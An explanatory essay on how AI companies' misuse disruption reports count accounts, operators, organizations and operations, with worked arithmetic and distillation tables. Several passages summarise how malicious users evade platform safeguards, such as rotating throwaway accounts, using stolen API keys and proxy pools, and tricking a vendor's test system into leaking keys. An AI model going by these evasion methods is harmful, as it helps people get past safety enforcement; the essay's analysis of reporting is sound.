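# Counting actors versus counting behaviors in reports of AI misuse

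## What can be counted when an AI company bans malicious users?

A disruption report is a publication in which an AI company describes malicious use of its models that it detected and stopped. The malicious users run romance scams, break into company networks, write covert propaganda for governments or try to copy the model itself, and the company mainly responds by banning their accounts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began publishing on such cases in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 "networks", according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered two, one Russian and one Iranian. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed three reports in 2025 and covers nine months of cases involving its Claude models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's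 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on misuse of Google's Gemini model, and also on the group's own research and the break-ins that Google's Mandiant investigators respond to.

Most of these publications contain numbers, which are easy to misread because the publications count different things. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026), a press story about one OpenAI disclosure, says in its subheading that OpenAI identified over 15,000 user accounts, but its text refers to 15,000 users. The accounts were part of an attempt at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model on them. Distillers often use large pools of fake accounts. Anthropic attributed one pool of nearly 5,000 to a single company, Alibaba, so the 15,000 accounts may well represent far fewer than 15,000 people.

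### How a case arises

The outline on Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page has six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI's cases follow much the same course.

A company can count only the misuse that has been detected. Detection can start with automated tools that flag suspicious activity, with staff who enforce the company's rules, or with a tip from outside. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud ring that the company began to investigate after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Wagner mercenary group. Investigators may also notice the output first, as in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which recounts how an inquiry into some AI-generated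 social media posts led to a sham think tank with copied articles and an invented "sovereignty index".

Investigators then review what the account's user was doing and look for linked accounts. The evidence for a link is often circumstantial. In one case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the users of a small set of accounts wrote their prompts in Chinese, worked mostly during mainland Chinese business hours, hid their location with VPNs and drafted emails in the name of the same Hong Kong consultancy. Any one of these habits would fit many innocent people, but OpenAI concluded from the combination that the accounts were part of one operation. Attribution, the judgment that an identified person or organization is behind an activity, comes later, if at all. Anthropic attempts it only "where the evidence allows".

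A ban closes accounts, but the people who used them may return. When Anthropic shut down Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude returned within days of a ban. The next total of banned accounts can therefore include new accounts used by the same people. The company also uses what it learned to improve its detection tools, so next month's bans are based on somewhat different detection methods from last month's.

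Disruption reports cover only the misuse that a company detected and then thought worth describing. Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most notable and novel.

### From a request to an operation

A unit of count is whatever adds one to a total. The smallest unit in these reports is the request, which is one message to the model, usually counted together with its reply as an "exchange". The number of requests measures how heavily somebody used the model, and one actor can account for a very large number. By Anthropic's count, a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 fake dating apps, with Claude playing the dates, accounted for about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

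An account is one registered login or one API customer, whose software calls the model directly. A single case can involve both, as did a Cambodian romance scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait", which used a set of ChatGPT logins and one API customer. The reports also describe many accounts on other companies' services, which can be mistaken for accounts with the AI company. For example, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to one Claude account, which it tied to a French advertising agency. The sites had 70 matching accounts on the social network X, and more than 250 other accounts posted comments. A count of accounts misusing Claude would include only the one Claude account.

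A cluster is a group of accounts or incidents that investigators have linked by shared evidence. A company can report a cluster without identifying who is behind it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters, which are equally valid even though OpenAI linked only the first to a likely organization. The people behind the first complained online about data centers and electricity prices, and OpenAI judged that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The second produced cartoons and comments against American tariffs. Its users wrote like people connected with China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to.

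An operator is a person who uses one or more accounts for a malicious purpose. Some operators have exactly one account, but others use several, share one, or have none of their own. When Anthropic investigated an account that had produced a grant application for poxvirus research, it found that a reseller was using the account to relay messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, a hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) targeted European political parties for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. This person might not appear at all in a tally of accounts that malicious users had registered for themselves.

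The organization is the company, gang or state body that operators work for. Even one banned account can correspond to a large operation. OpenAI banned a single ChatGPT account tied to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement, and the status reports that person had asked ChatGPT to edit described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. The word "organization" can also mislead readers when it refers to something closer to an account than to a company. When Anthropic writes that it banned a "fleet of throwaway organizations" in the dating-app case, it seems to mean customer workspaces on its own platform, which anybody can set up and abandon.

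The last unit is the operation, a connected series of malicious acts with one aim. Companies also call it a campaign, and they often call the group of accounts behind it a network. One organization can run several operations or join others in a single one, so an operation isn't simply a larger unit than an organization. Deciding where one operation ends and another begins also takes judgment. The Cambodian ring that WhatsApp pointed out ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes, and OpenAI treated all of it as one scam operation. Anthropic put four people who were preparing material for Russian state media, each with their own account, under one case label but referred to their work as four operations. Neither choice is wrong, but adding the two companies' totals together would mix different units.

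Much of the confusion comes from "threat actor", the industry's usual term for whoever is behind malicious activity. It can refer to an account, an operator or an organization. In Anthropic's report, the "actor" behind a Russian espionage campaign has several operators, while the "actor" behind the attacks on European parties is one person.

### Techniques

Apart from the request, the units so far group misuse by who did it or by which acts belong together. A technique is a recurring way of doing something malicious, regardless of who does it. Writing phishing messages (messages that trick the recipient into giving up a password or money) is one technique whether a spy, a gang or a teenager does it. A single operator may use a dozen techniques and share any of them with a thousand others. Anthropic found this sort of overlap among its cyber cases. None of the operations depended on an entirely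 new technique, and both spies and petty criminals relied on familiar ones such as phishing and stolen passwords.

An AI company that bans malicious users can count the different techniques that appear in their activity, or it can count observations, where an observation is one recorded instance of a technique in the activity of one account. Anthropic studied techniques by matching the activity of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of cyberattack behavior. Because each observation belongs to an account, a person with many accounts can contribute the same technique many times.

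### Numerators and denominators

A count, such as 100 banned accounts, is a numerator, the number of cases somebody found. To work out how common misuse is, you also need a denominator, the total from which the cases came. A hundred malicious accounts are one in 10,000 if the company has a million active accounts, but one in 100, a serious problem, if it has 10,000. This share, for a defined population and period, is the prevalence of misuse.

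The numerator and denominator of a prevalence rate have to be in the same unit. If the hundred accounts belong to 36 people, the prevalence of malicious people is 36 divided by the number of people who use the service. Dividing 36 by a million accounts gives the prevalence of neither malicious people nor malicious accounts.

A share of bans is a different measure. If 70 of the 100 banned accounts wrote malware (malicious software), then malware makes up 70% of the bans, whether the company has 10,000 customers or a billion.

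### One month, 100 accounts

Suppose a company bans 100 accounts in a month. This example is simpler than real cases because each user does only one kind of thing. One malware developer ran 60 of the accounts. Five operators at a scam company shared another 10 and wrote only phishing messages. The remaining 30 belonged to unrelated people with one account each, of whom 20 wrote phishing messages and 10 wrote malware. A person who works alone counts as an organization of one.

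| Who used the accounts | Technique | Accounts | Operators | Organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One malware developer | Malware writing | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| One scam company | Phishing messages | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Unrelated individuals | Phishing messages | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Unrelated individuals | Malware writing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **2 techniques** | **100** | **36** | **32** |
| Malware writing, share of total | | 70% | 31% | 34% |
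| Phishing messages, share of total | | 30% | 69% | 66% |

Malware is the company's leading problem by more than two to one if it counts accounts, but phishing leads by more than two to one if it counts operators and by nearly as much if it counts organizations. The facts about the month are the same in each case. The ranking reverses solely because the developer holds 60% of the accounts but makes up just under 3% of the operators. If the company counts different techniques, malware and phishing are tied at one each. Counting observations gives the same result as counting accounts, because the developer's 60 accounts supply 60 observations of malware writing.

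Which column to use depends on what the reader wants to measure. The account column is a fair record of how much banning the company did. The operator column comes closer to how many people were trying to do harm, but its accuracy depends on how well investigators traced 60 accounts to one developer.

Whether a report counts accounts or people affects its claims about prevalence, trends and defensive priorities. For prevalence, 100 accounts among all accounts and 36 people among all users are different rates, and either may be larger. For trends, suppose the company bans 120 of the developer's accounts next month instead of 60, and everything else stays the same. The account total rises by 60% while the number of operators stays at 36, so a report could describe the month as a surge or as no change, depending on which it counts. For priorities, a company that can fund only one new defense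 and decides by number of accounts will choose malware detection, even though most of the people it banned were writing phishing messages.

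## Which units do the published reports use?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly publish case studies. Each describes one operation or group and includes whatever numbers the investigators had, so the unit varies from case to case. The main exception is Anthropic's June 2026 study, which starts from a fixed set of 832 banned accounts. The table compares eight of the reports, and its last column lists only omissions that matter for counting.

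| Publisher | Date | Headline unit | Other units given | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2025 | Case (10) | Campaigns, types of operator, social media comments | Number of ChatGPT accounts in several cases |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Network (over 40 since February 2024) | Clusters, operators, individual users | Number of ChatGPT accounts in most cases |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | Named operation | Clusters, one API customer, victims | Number of ChatGPT accounts in the scam cases |
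| OpenAI | June 2026 | Cluster (2) | Campaigns, accounts on X | Number of ChatGPT accounts in either cluster |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Account (832) | Techniques | Number of people behind the accounts |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Campaign (1) | One cluster, two operators, Telegram channels | Number of ChatGPT accounts |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Case | Numbered actors, clusters, operators, victims, seven harm areas | Typical misuse |
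| Google Threat Intelligence Group | May 2026 | Actor, named or unnamed | Malware families, prompts, techniques | Number of accounts disabled |

The reports have largely kept to case studies. OpenAI used them in its February 2025 report to illustrate the types of threat it had disrupted. The two operations in its October 2026 report are called "Dark Clark" (Russian) and "Bogus Bylines" (Iranian). Anthropic's reports of March, August and November 2025 also consisted of case studies, and the November report documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. Anthropic's September 2026 report groups its cases into seven types of harm: hacking, covert influence, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, the development of conventional weapons, and distillation.

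Google's format is looser. Google Threat Intelligence Group published an AI Threat Tracker in November 2025 to update an analysis from that January, and further editions followed in February, May, September and November 2026. The May edition is organized by development, such as AI-written malware and the pooling of model accounts, and uses actors as examples. The trackers also cover more than Gemini. Google describes the November 2026 edition as covering "Gemini and other non-Google tools", and a leading case in the May edition concerns criminals who used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw, although Google doesn't believe they used Gemini. The number of cases in a tracker is therefore not the number of Gemini cases that Google chose to publish.

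### What one case contains

Cases differ a good deal in how many people they cover and how those people are connected. Three entries in the table of contents of OpenAI's October 2025 report illustrate this. One covers a single Russian-speaking operator who used several accounts to develop malware. The next covers a cluster of Korean-language accounts, many of them active in the same narrow time windows and each apparently devoted to one task. The operators probably work together, but OpenAI doesn't say how many there are. A later entry groups several users who appeared to have ties to Chinese government entities. One wanted help with promotional material for a social media monitoring tool, and another with a proposal for tracking the travel of Uyghurs. OpenAI thought this looked like the activity of individuals rather than of an institution, and the users may never have met.

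A case can also contain more than one group. OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) covers accounts with possible links to North Korea. Some behaved like a group the security industry calls Velvet Chollima or Kimsuky, while others may have belonged to a different actor.

The choice of unit affects even simple counts. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that four of its ten cases probably originated in China. One of the four is titled "Vixen and Keyhole Panda", after two Chinese hacking groups. Splitting that case in two would make the count five out of eleven.

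Anthropic numbers its cyber cases by Generative Threat Group (GTG), its internal label for an actor it has seen abusing AI. A GTG can be much broader than one person. GTG-50014 covers several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. The affiliates seem to have their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they were part of one operation. An analyst who gave more weight to the separate tools might have assigned several numbers.

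Google's labels partly reflect how much the company knows about a group. The trade publication TechInformed explains that APT (for "advanced persistent threat") usually marks a state-backed group, while a name beginning with UNC is temporary. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group used both kinds of label and also described actors with no label, such as a suspected Chinese actor that targeted a Japanese technology firm. It noted that UNC5673 overlaps with another group, which it tracks as TEMP.Hex. The number of labels in a tracker is therefore only a rough guide to the number of groups.

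Counting the people involved in a case is also difficult when some of them took part unknowingly. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operation had recruited people in Latin America to do research for a sham institute. OpenAI believes they had no idea whom they were working for. A count of the operation's staff would include them, but a count of its operators would not, since they had no malicious purpose.

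The same actor can also appear in two companies' reports under different names. In October 2025 OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. Adding up both companies' cases would count that actor twice. Other publishers may use a different kind of unit. In July 2026 Microsoft reported on a method of data theft and malware delivery that it called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic describes the same method as part of the work of GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor, so the two names aren't interchangeable in a list.

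### Exact numbers for comments, vague ones for accounts

The reports give many numbers, but few are counts of accounts with the AI company. In a case it named "Sneer Review", OpenAI counted 220 comments that its model had written to attack a Pakistani activist, and compared them with the 199 comments displayed under the relevant video. It didn't say how many ChatGPT accounts produced the 220 comments. In other cases, the reports describe the accounts as "a small network", "a small set" or "a cluster".

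The August 2026 report on the sham think tank is similar. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles from the think tank's website and found that 34 were copies. It could also tell two operators apart by their work. One wrote German posts for a Telegram channel, and the other made logos for a dozen channels. It is unclear how many accounts the two used or whether there were more operators.

Some reports give numbers of victims. OpenAI judged that the romance scam "Date Bait" was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It relied mainly on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, which it couldn't verify, and it warned that such fragmentary evidence makes scams hard to compare. Anthropic counted more than 20 organizations that GTG-20006 had targeted, and roughly 200 corporate customers whose data one ShinyHunters affiliate took by breaking into a single software provider. These figures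 are useful for judging harm but are little help in estimating how many people are misusing the model, since one capable actor can account for a very large number of victims.

Google's figures use different units. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that the North Korean group APT45 had sent "thousands" of repetitive prompts about software flaws, and listed four malware families that use AI to hide what they do. It also listed 13 entries from MITRE ATT&CK and 12 from MITRE ATLAS, a related catalog of attacks that involve AI systems, each with one or two short examples. A technique gets one row whether one actor tried it once or many actors use it every day, so the lists show the variety of techniques but not how often they are used. When Google (2026) announced the February edition, it said it had disabled "associated accounts", and the May edition also mentions disabling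 malicious accounts, but neither gives a number.

### One thing under several names

Loose wording usually does little harm in a single case study, because readers can tell what it means from context. But it can make cases hard to count.

OpenAI's June 2026 report uses several terms for the same two clusters of ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI calls each cluster a "campaign", but uses "network" on the title page of each case. It refers to the people behind the first cluster as "the actor" in one sentence and "the actors" in the next. In the conclusion, it calls the two clusters both "cases" and "operations", although in the introduction it also refers to them together as "the operation".

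The meaning of "cluster" changes too. OpenAI describes a third cluster, made up of accounts on X that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been compromised. None of them seems to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI then refers to X accounts from the "Tech and Tariffs" cluster, which it had earlier defined as a set of ChatGPT accounts. It also judges that the third cluster was probably part of the same operation as "Tech and Tariffs", so a careful reader could count two clusters or three. OpenAI has also reissued one of the cases on its own page, *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), so anyone who counts publications will count that case twice.

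The other companies' reports have the same problem. In its summary of the case of the unknown software flaw, Google Threat Intelligence Group refers to one criminal "threat actor", but in the fuller description, several prominent actors planned the attack as partners. In Anthropic's account of GTG-50014, "the actor" sometimes means a single affiliate, even though the GTG number, which is supposed to identify an actor, covers all the affiliates.

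The wording matters more when a report gives a total. Anthropic's June 2026 study uses "accounts", "actors" and "cases" for the same 832 records. Anthropic had banned 832 accounts. "832 actors" suggests as many separate people or groups, and "832 cases" suggests as many investigations, each of which might cover several accounts. In the earlier example of a company that banned 100 accounts, the same slip would count 36 people as 100.

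### Why the companies publish cases

Case studies suit the companies' stated reasons for publishing. Anthropic wants to help other developers recognize similar patterns on their own platforms, and to show governments and civil society how new threats take shape. It also considers itself responsible for disclosing malicious use of its services. OpenAI likewise hopes to help industry, governments and the public identify and disrupt such operations. A total of banned accounts would be of little use for any of these purposes, because knowing how many accounts were behind a scam doesn't help people recognize it. A detailed description can help, and OpenAI credited Anthropic's detailed reporting for the link to the A2Z actor.

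A case study can also include its evidence. OpenAI's reports contain screenshots of posts and the names of websites, so an outsider can look up some of the sham think tank's articles and compare them with the originals. A bare total is much harder for an outsider to check because the account records are private.

Companies also have reason to withhold some details to protect their investigations, because malicious users adapt to what they read. In October 2025 OpenAI described a scam network that asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its output, apparently because people online had begun to treat them as a sign of AI writing. It also quoted the French agency VIGINUM, which had found that one Russian operation used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published reports about it. This is a good reason to withhold detection methods but a weaker reason to withhold the size of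 a cluster, since an operator who has lost eight accounts already knows how many there were.

### What a reader can infer from chosen cases

Anthropic chose its September 2026 cases because they were notable and novel. OpenAI called the findings on China in its October 2025 report a "limited snapshot", based on a selection of the activity it had disrupted. Cases selected this way can show that something happened and, if the description is good enough, how it happened, but they can't show how often it happens, however many there are. Even a single well-documented case can be important. The case of GTG-20006, for example, shows that at least one espionage group has used AI agents to check whether security products detect its malware and to rebuild the malware when they do.

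Two of Anthropic's general claims need different kinds of evidence. Anthropic wrote that a way of running autonomous attacks, which it first described in November 2025, has since spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One good case for each class would support that. It also wrote that AI carried out or coordinated the activity directly in a majority of the operations in the report. This may well be true of the report, but such an operation is more novel than one in which a criminal asks for a translation, so Anthropic was more likely to include it. These operations could be a small minority of everything Anthropic stopped, even if they are a majority of the published cases.

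There are signs that typical misuse is more routine than the published cases. OpenAI noted in October 2025 that most scammers' interactions with ChatGPT involved simple tasks such as translation, but the examples it gave were more ambitious scams. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May 2026 that malicious users, like ordinary users, most often use AI for research and troubleshooting. But the first development in its summary was one it had never seen before, the AI-assisted discovery of the unknown software flaw.

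Press coverage can widen the gap. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, covered the September tracker under a headline about attackers in general. A single example could show that AI gave one such attacker this reach, but a selection of cases can't show how many others have gained it.

Choosing cases for novelty also makes it hard to interpret what is missing from the reports. The first romance scam to greet its targets with a chatbot is worth a case study, but the fiftieth probably isn't, so a kind of misuse can disappear from the reports because it has become common. The same caution applies to Anthropic's statement that, apart from one distillation case, none of its September 2026 cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. That could reflect better safeguards, fewer users, or which cases Anthropic picked. For cyber operations,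 Anthropic added that it had found no malicious activity on those models. This is a stronger claim because it seems to cover everything Anthropic detected, including cases it didn't publish.

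## How well does the number of accounts stand for the number of people?

Accounts are the easiest unit for an AI company to count. Each one has a record in the company's database, so the total is exact and available as soon as the bans go through. Accounts are also what a company bans, since it can ban a person only by closing the logins and API keys it believes that person uses.

Anthropic (2025) listed 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. In an August 2025 update, Anthropic (2025) listed 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The total for the second half of 2025 was 1.45 million, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, an article that quotes the hub's January 2026 figures. Anthropic can ban an account for any violation of its usage policy, so many of these accounts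 may have had nothing to do with scams, hacking or propaganda. The totals also don't show how many people were behind the accounts, and there may be far fewer people than accounts or, less obviously, more.

### One person with many accounts

In a June 2025 case that OpenAI named "ScopeCreep", a Russian-speaking actor developed Windows malware and hid it in a fake copy of a popular tool for video gamers. The actor signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then switched to a new account. The number of accounts is therefore roughly the number of improvements the actor asked for. Someone who did the same work in one account would have added one to the total. OpenAI didn't publish how many accounts it banned.

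By contrast, the Russian-language malware developer in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case from the company's October 2025 report, kept a small number of accounts and worked on the same code across conversations. OpenAI took this as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing. The two developers were doing similar work, but they could add very different amounts to an account total because one discarded accounts and the other reused them. Even treating the October case as the work of one operator is a judgment. OpenAI also thought the accounts were affiliated with Russian-speaking criminal groups, because it had seen their users post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups.

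In one of its September 2026 cases, Anthropic reported that a single person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news in support of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The person rotated through the accounts to evade usage limits and detection. In another case, an Iranian malware developer used free accounts spread across 16 "single-operator organizations". These organizations seem to have been customer workspaces, so a reader who took the word literally would count 16 organizations where Anthropic identified one actor.

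Some accounts that belong to a malicious user have no malicious activity on them. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small team of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones, and found that eight had only ordinary freelance work. In its weapons cases, Anthropic bans every account it can link to an actor, so the team would add nine to a total of banned accounts but only one to a total of accounts used for weapons work. Neither figure is the size of the team, which Anthropic didn't give.

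### Many people behind one account

More than a dozen unrelated customers used the reseller account that produced the poxvirus grant application. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese AI companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers. A count of subscriptions would then understate the number of people taking part.

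Sometimes a whole office uses one account. Anthropic traced three accounts to Chinese municipal security services, and judged that the work came from an individual analyst, a police academic and an entire municipal bureau. The bureau had written a manual so that its staff could all use Claude in the same way. The bureau's account could represent any number of staff.

Other users have no account with the AI company. The platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude served dozens of researchers. When Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, its developers came back with consumer subscriptions under new identities. The researchers continued to reach Claude through partner services that retain no data, so the new subscriptions did not indicate how many researchers were using the platform.

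### Stolen keys

When someone uses a stolen API key, the account belongs to the victim. Anthropic pointed out that a stolen key gives the thief something to sell, computing power at the victim's expense, and cover, because the activity appears under the legitimate owner's name.

One affiliate of the ShinyHunters collective used a single stolen key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe another company and continue an attack on a nonprofit. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's testing system into revealing its keys for several AI providers. The criminal's tools then switched automatically to the stolen keys, and a later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties for a month rotated among stolen keys so that the attacks blended in with the key owners'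 normal traffic. Anthropic said the keys in these cases came from its customers' systems, not its own.

When someone uses a stolen key, a count of accounts with malicious activity would include the key's owner, who did nothing wrong, and leave out the thief. A thief using keys from ten customers would look like ten malicious customers. If the company cancels the keys but leaves the victims' accounts open, a count of banned accounts would not include the thief at all. Brokers also sell stolen keys to fraudulent resellers, who bring in new keys as the old ones run out, so one victim's account may carry requests from many strangers.

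### Returning after a ban

A person who comes back under a new name is counted again in the account total. OpenAI banned accounts connected to Comm&Sense, a Philippine marketing company that produced political comments in bulk, and believes the same actor then tried several times to return. It also found new accounts linked to STORM-2035, a probably Iranian influence operation, which it first disrupted in August 2024. The operators had become more careful to keep different parts of their work separate, which makes it harder to recognize them as the same people.

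Some of these people also use more than one company's models. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic that a banned user had returned to OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to a Claude account that was mass-producing Kenyan political posts. If the same person was behind the accounts on both platforms, adding the two companies' totals would count that person at least twice.

### Distillation

The gap between accounts and organizations is widest in distillation cases. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI labs: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported on a letter in which Anthropic attributed almost 25,000 accounts to one company. Anthropic's September report added figures for five labs.

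The table lists these alongside a campaign against Gemini that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in February 2026. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published figures, most of which are rounded or given as minimums.

| Campaign | Organizations | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account | Exchanges per organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February disclosure) | 3 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | 670 | 5.3 million |
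| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 1 | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | 1,150 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | 1 | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools | Over 151 million | Unknown | 151 million |
| Moonshot, ten days of relayed requests | 1 | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 56 | 300,000 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 1 | No total given | Over 23 million | Unknown | 23 million |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 1 | Not given | Over 12.1 million | Unknown | 12.1 million |
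| Zhipu, ten days in June, one extraction system | 1 | 273 | 770,609 | 2,800 | 770,609 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 1 | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 270 | 400,000 |
| Unnamed, against Gemini | Not given | Not given | Over 100,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of organizations, since one lab might use 273 accounts or almost 25,000. It is also a poor guide to how much material a lab collected. Zhipu got about 50 times as many exchanges from each account in ten days as Moonshot did in its relay in the same length of time. Google's 100,000 prompts could have come from about 35 accounts at Zhipu's rate or about 375 at Xiaomi's.

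Averages also hide differences between labs. In the February disclosure, the mean is 5.3 million exchanges per lab, but MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, Moonshot averaged at least 3,400 exchanges per account, and the other two labs together averaged fewer than 600.

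The two account figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. The letter gives almost 25,000 accounts for about six weeks, while the September report describes two main pools over an overlapping period and gives a size only for the first, nearly 5,000. The second pool may have been much larger, or Anthropic may have defined the campaign's scope differently. It's therefore unsafe to divide the 151 million exchanges by either number. On the busiest day in the September report, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges, or about 860 each. The letter's figures average only about 26 per account per day, but many accounts may have been active for only part of the six weeks, which would lower the average.

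Proxy services, which resell access to AI models, make it harder to tell whose accounts these were. Anthropic reports that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so adding up each lab's accounts could count some of them more than once. The almost 300,000 requests that Moonshot relayed came from many of its own customers, who weren't malicious and thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, needed no accounts to get transcripts of conversations with Claude because it bought them ready-made from data vendors.

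The number of organizations is small by comparison. Anthropic's September report covers seven labs, and the US agencies name six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list, making eight in total. The agencies also say that these companies deliberately spread their activity over several AI providers, so an industry-wide total of accounts would include the same company's accounts at each provider. None of the disclosures gives the number of people involved, although Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

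### The arithmetic

The relationship between accounts and operators can be written as an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

**accounts = operators × mean accounts per operator ÷ mean operators per account**

Each operator can be paired with each account they use. The number of such pairs equals the number of operators times the mean number of accounts per operator, and it also equals the number of accounts times the mean number of operators per account. Setting these two products equal and rearranging gives the identity. If nobody shares an account, the last term is 1 and can be omitted.

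In the earlier example of a company that banned 100 accounts, one malware developer had 60 accounts, five scammers shared ten, and 30 people had one each. If each scammer used all ten shared accounts, there were 60 + 50 + 30 = 140 pairings of an operator with an account. The 36 operators then used an average of 3.9 accounts each, and each account had an average of 1.4 operators. Multiplying 36 by 3.9 and dividing by 1.4 gives the 100 accounts, allowing for rounding.

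The mean of 3.9 accounts per operator does not describe any operator in the example, because most had one account and a single developer pulled the average up. A company that estimated the number of operators from a sample of its bans would get a very different result depending on whether the sample included that developer's accounts.

The published cases show how far the ratio of people to accounts can vary. A total of 100 accounts would mean three or four people if every operator behaved like the one in Bangladesh, and more than 1,200 if every account were like the poxvirus reseller's, though many of those people might only be evading a regional block. Neither is a realistic average, but without an estimate of the ratio, the total is compatible with both. The ratio can also change from month to month, for instance when bans lead the same people to open more accounts.

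### How companies link accounts, and what happens when they get it wrong

To count operators rather than accounts, investigators look for evidence that several accounts have the same user. Anthropic described its evidence in the February distillation cases in general terms: network addresses, technical data attached to requests, shared infrastructure and sometimes corroboration from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Investigators can use this kind of evidence to group accounts before they know which organization is behind them.

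Investigators who miss a link between accounts count one person as two, and those who make a wrong link count two people as one. Either mistake can greatly change the results, even when the set of banned accounts is the same. In the example, suppose investigators wrongly attribute the ten independent malware writers' accounts to the developer with 60. The number of operators falls from 36 to 26, and malware writers fall from 31% of operators to 4%. If investigators instead find no links among the 100 accounts the company banned and treat each account as a person, they count 100 operators, 70% of whom write malware.

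Investigators are more likely to miss links between accounts when the user is careful. Attributing 60 accounts to one person takes at least 59 links, and someone who uses each account for a single conversation leaves little evidence on any of them. A count of operators may therefore exaggerate the number of skilled operators in particular, because one person who hides well can look like several.

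Accounts are especially easy to link wrongly when unrelated people use the same service. Anthropic found that two of its Chinese surveillance cases had used the same commercial VPN exit point, the address from which a VPN's traffic reaches the internet. Many customers can share an exit point, so it is weak evidence of a link by itself. Accounts from a reseller can also share payment details and network addresses because the reseller set them all up, in which case those details identify the reseller rather than the user.

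Mistakes in linking accounts can affect the account total too, because companies use links to decide which ones to ban. A missed link can leave a malicious account open and make the total too low, while a wrong link can get an innocent customer banned and make it too high. The total is still an exact count of the company's bans, even if some of them were mistakes.

### The case for counting accounts

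Despite these problems, counting banned accounts has an advantage over counting operators because it requires no attribution. A company can report the total without deciding whether 60 accounts belong to one developer or three.

An outside auditor with access to the company's records could also check the account total, confirming that each account existed, that the company closed it in the stated period, and that no account appears twice. To check a total of 36 operators, the auditor would have to review the evidence for every link between accounts and might reasonably disagree with some of it. The company would still need to state its rules for counting accounts, because a closed customer workspace with 50 logins could count as one account or 50.

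Appeals provide a partial check on whether the bans were right. From July 2024 to December 2025, Anthropic reported a total of about 3.2 million bans, 123,000 appeals and 4,200 reversals. About 3% of appeals succeeded, and reversals came to about 0.1% of bans. The 0.1% figure isn't the rate of mistaken bans, because there were only about 4% as many appeals as bans. Some innocent users may not have appealed, and someone with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban.

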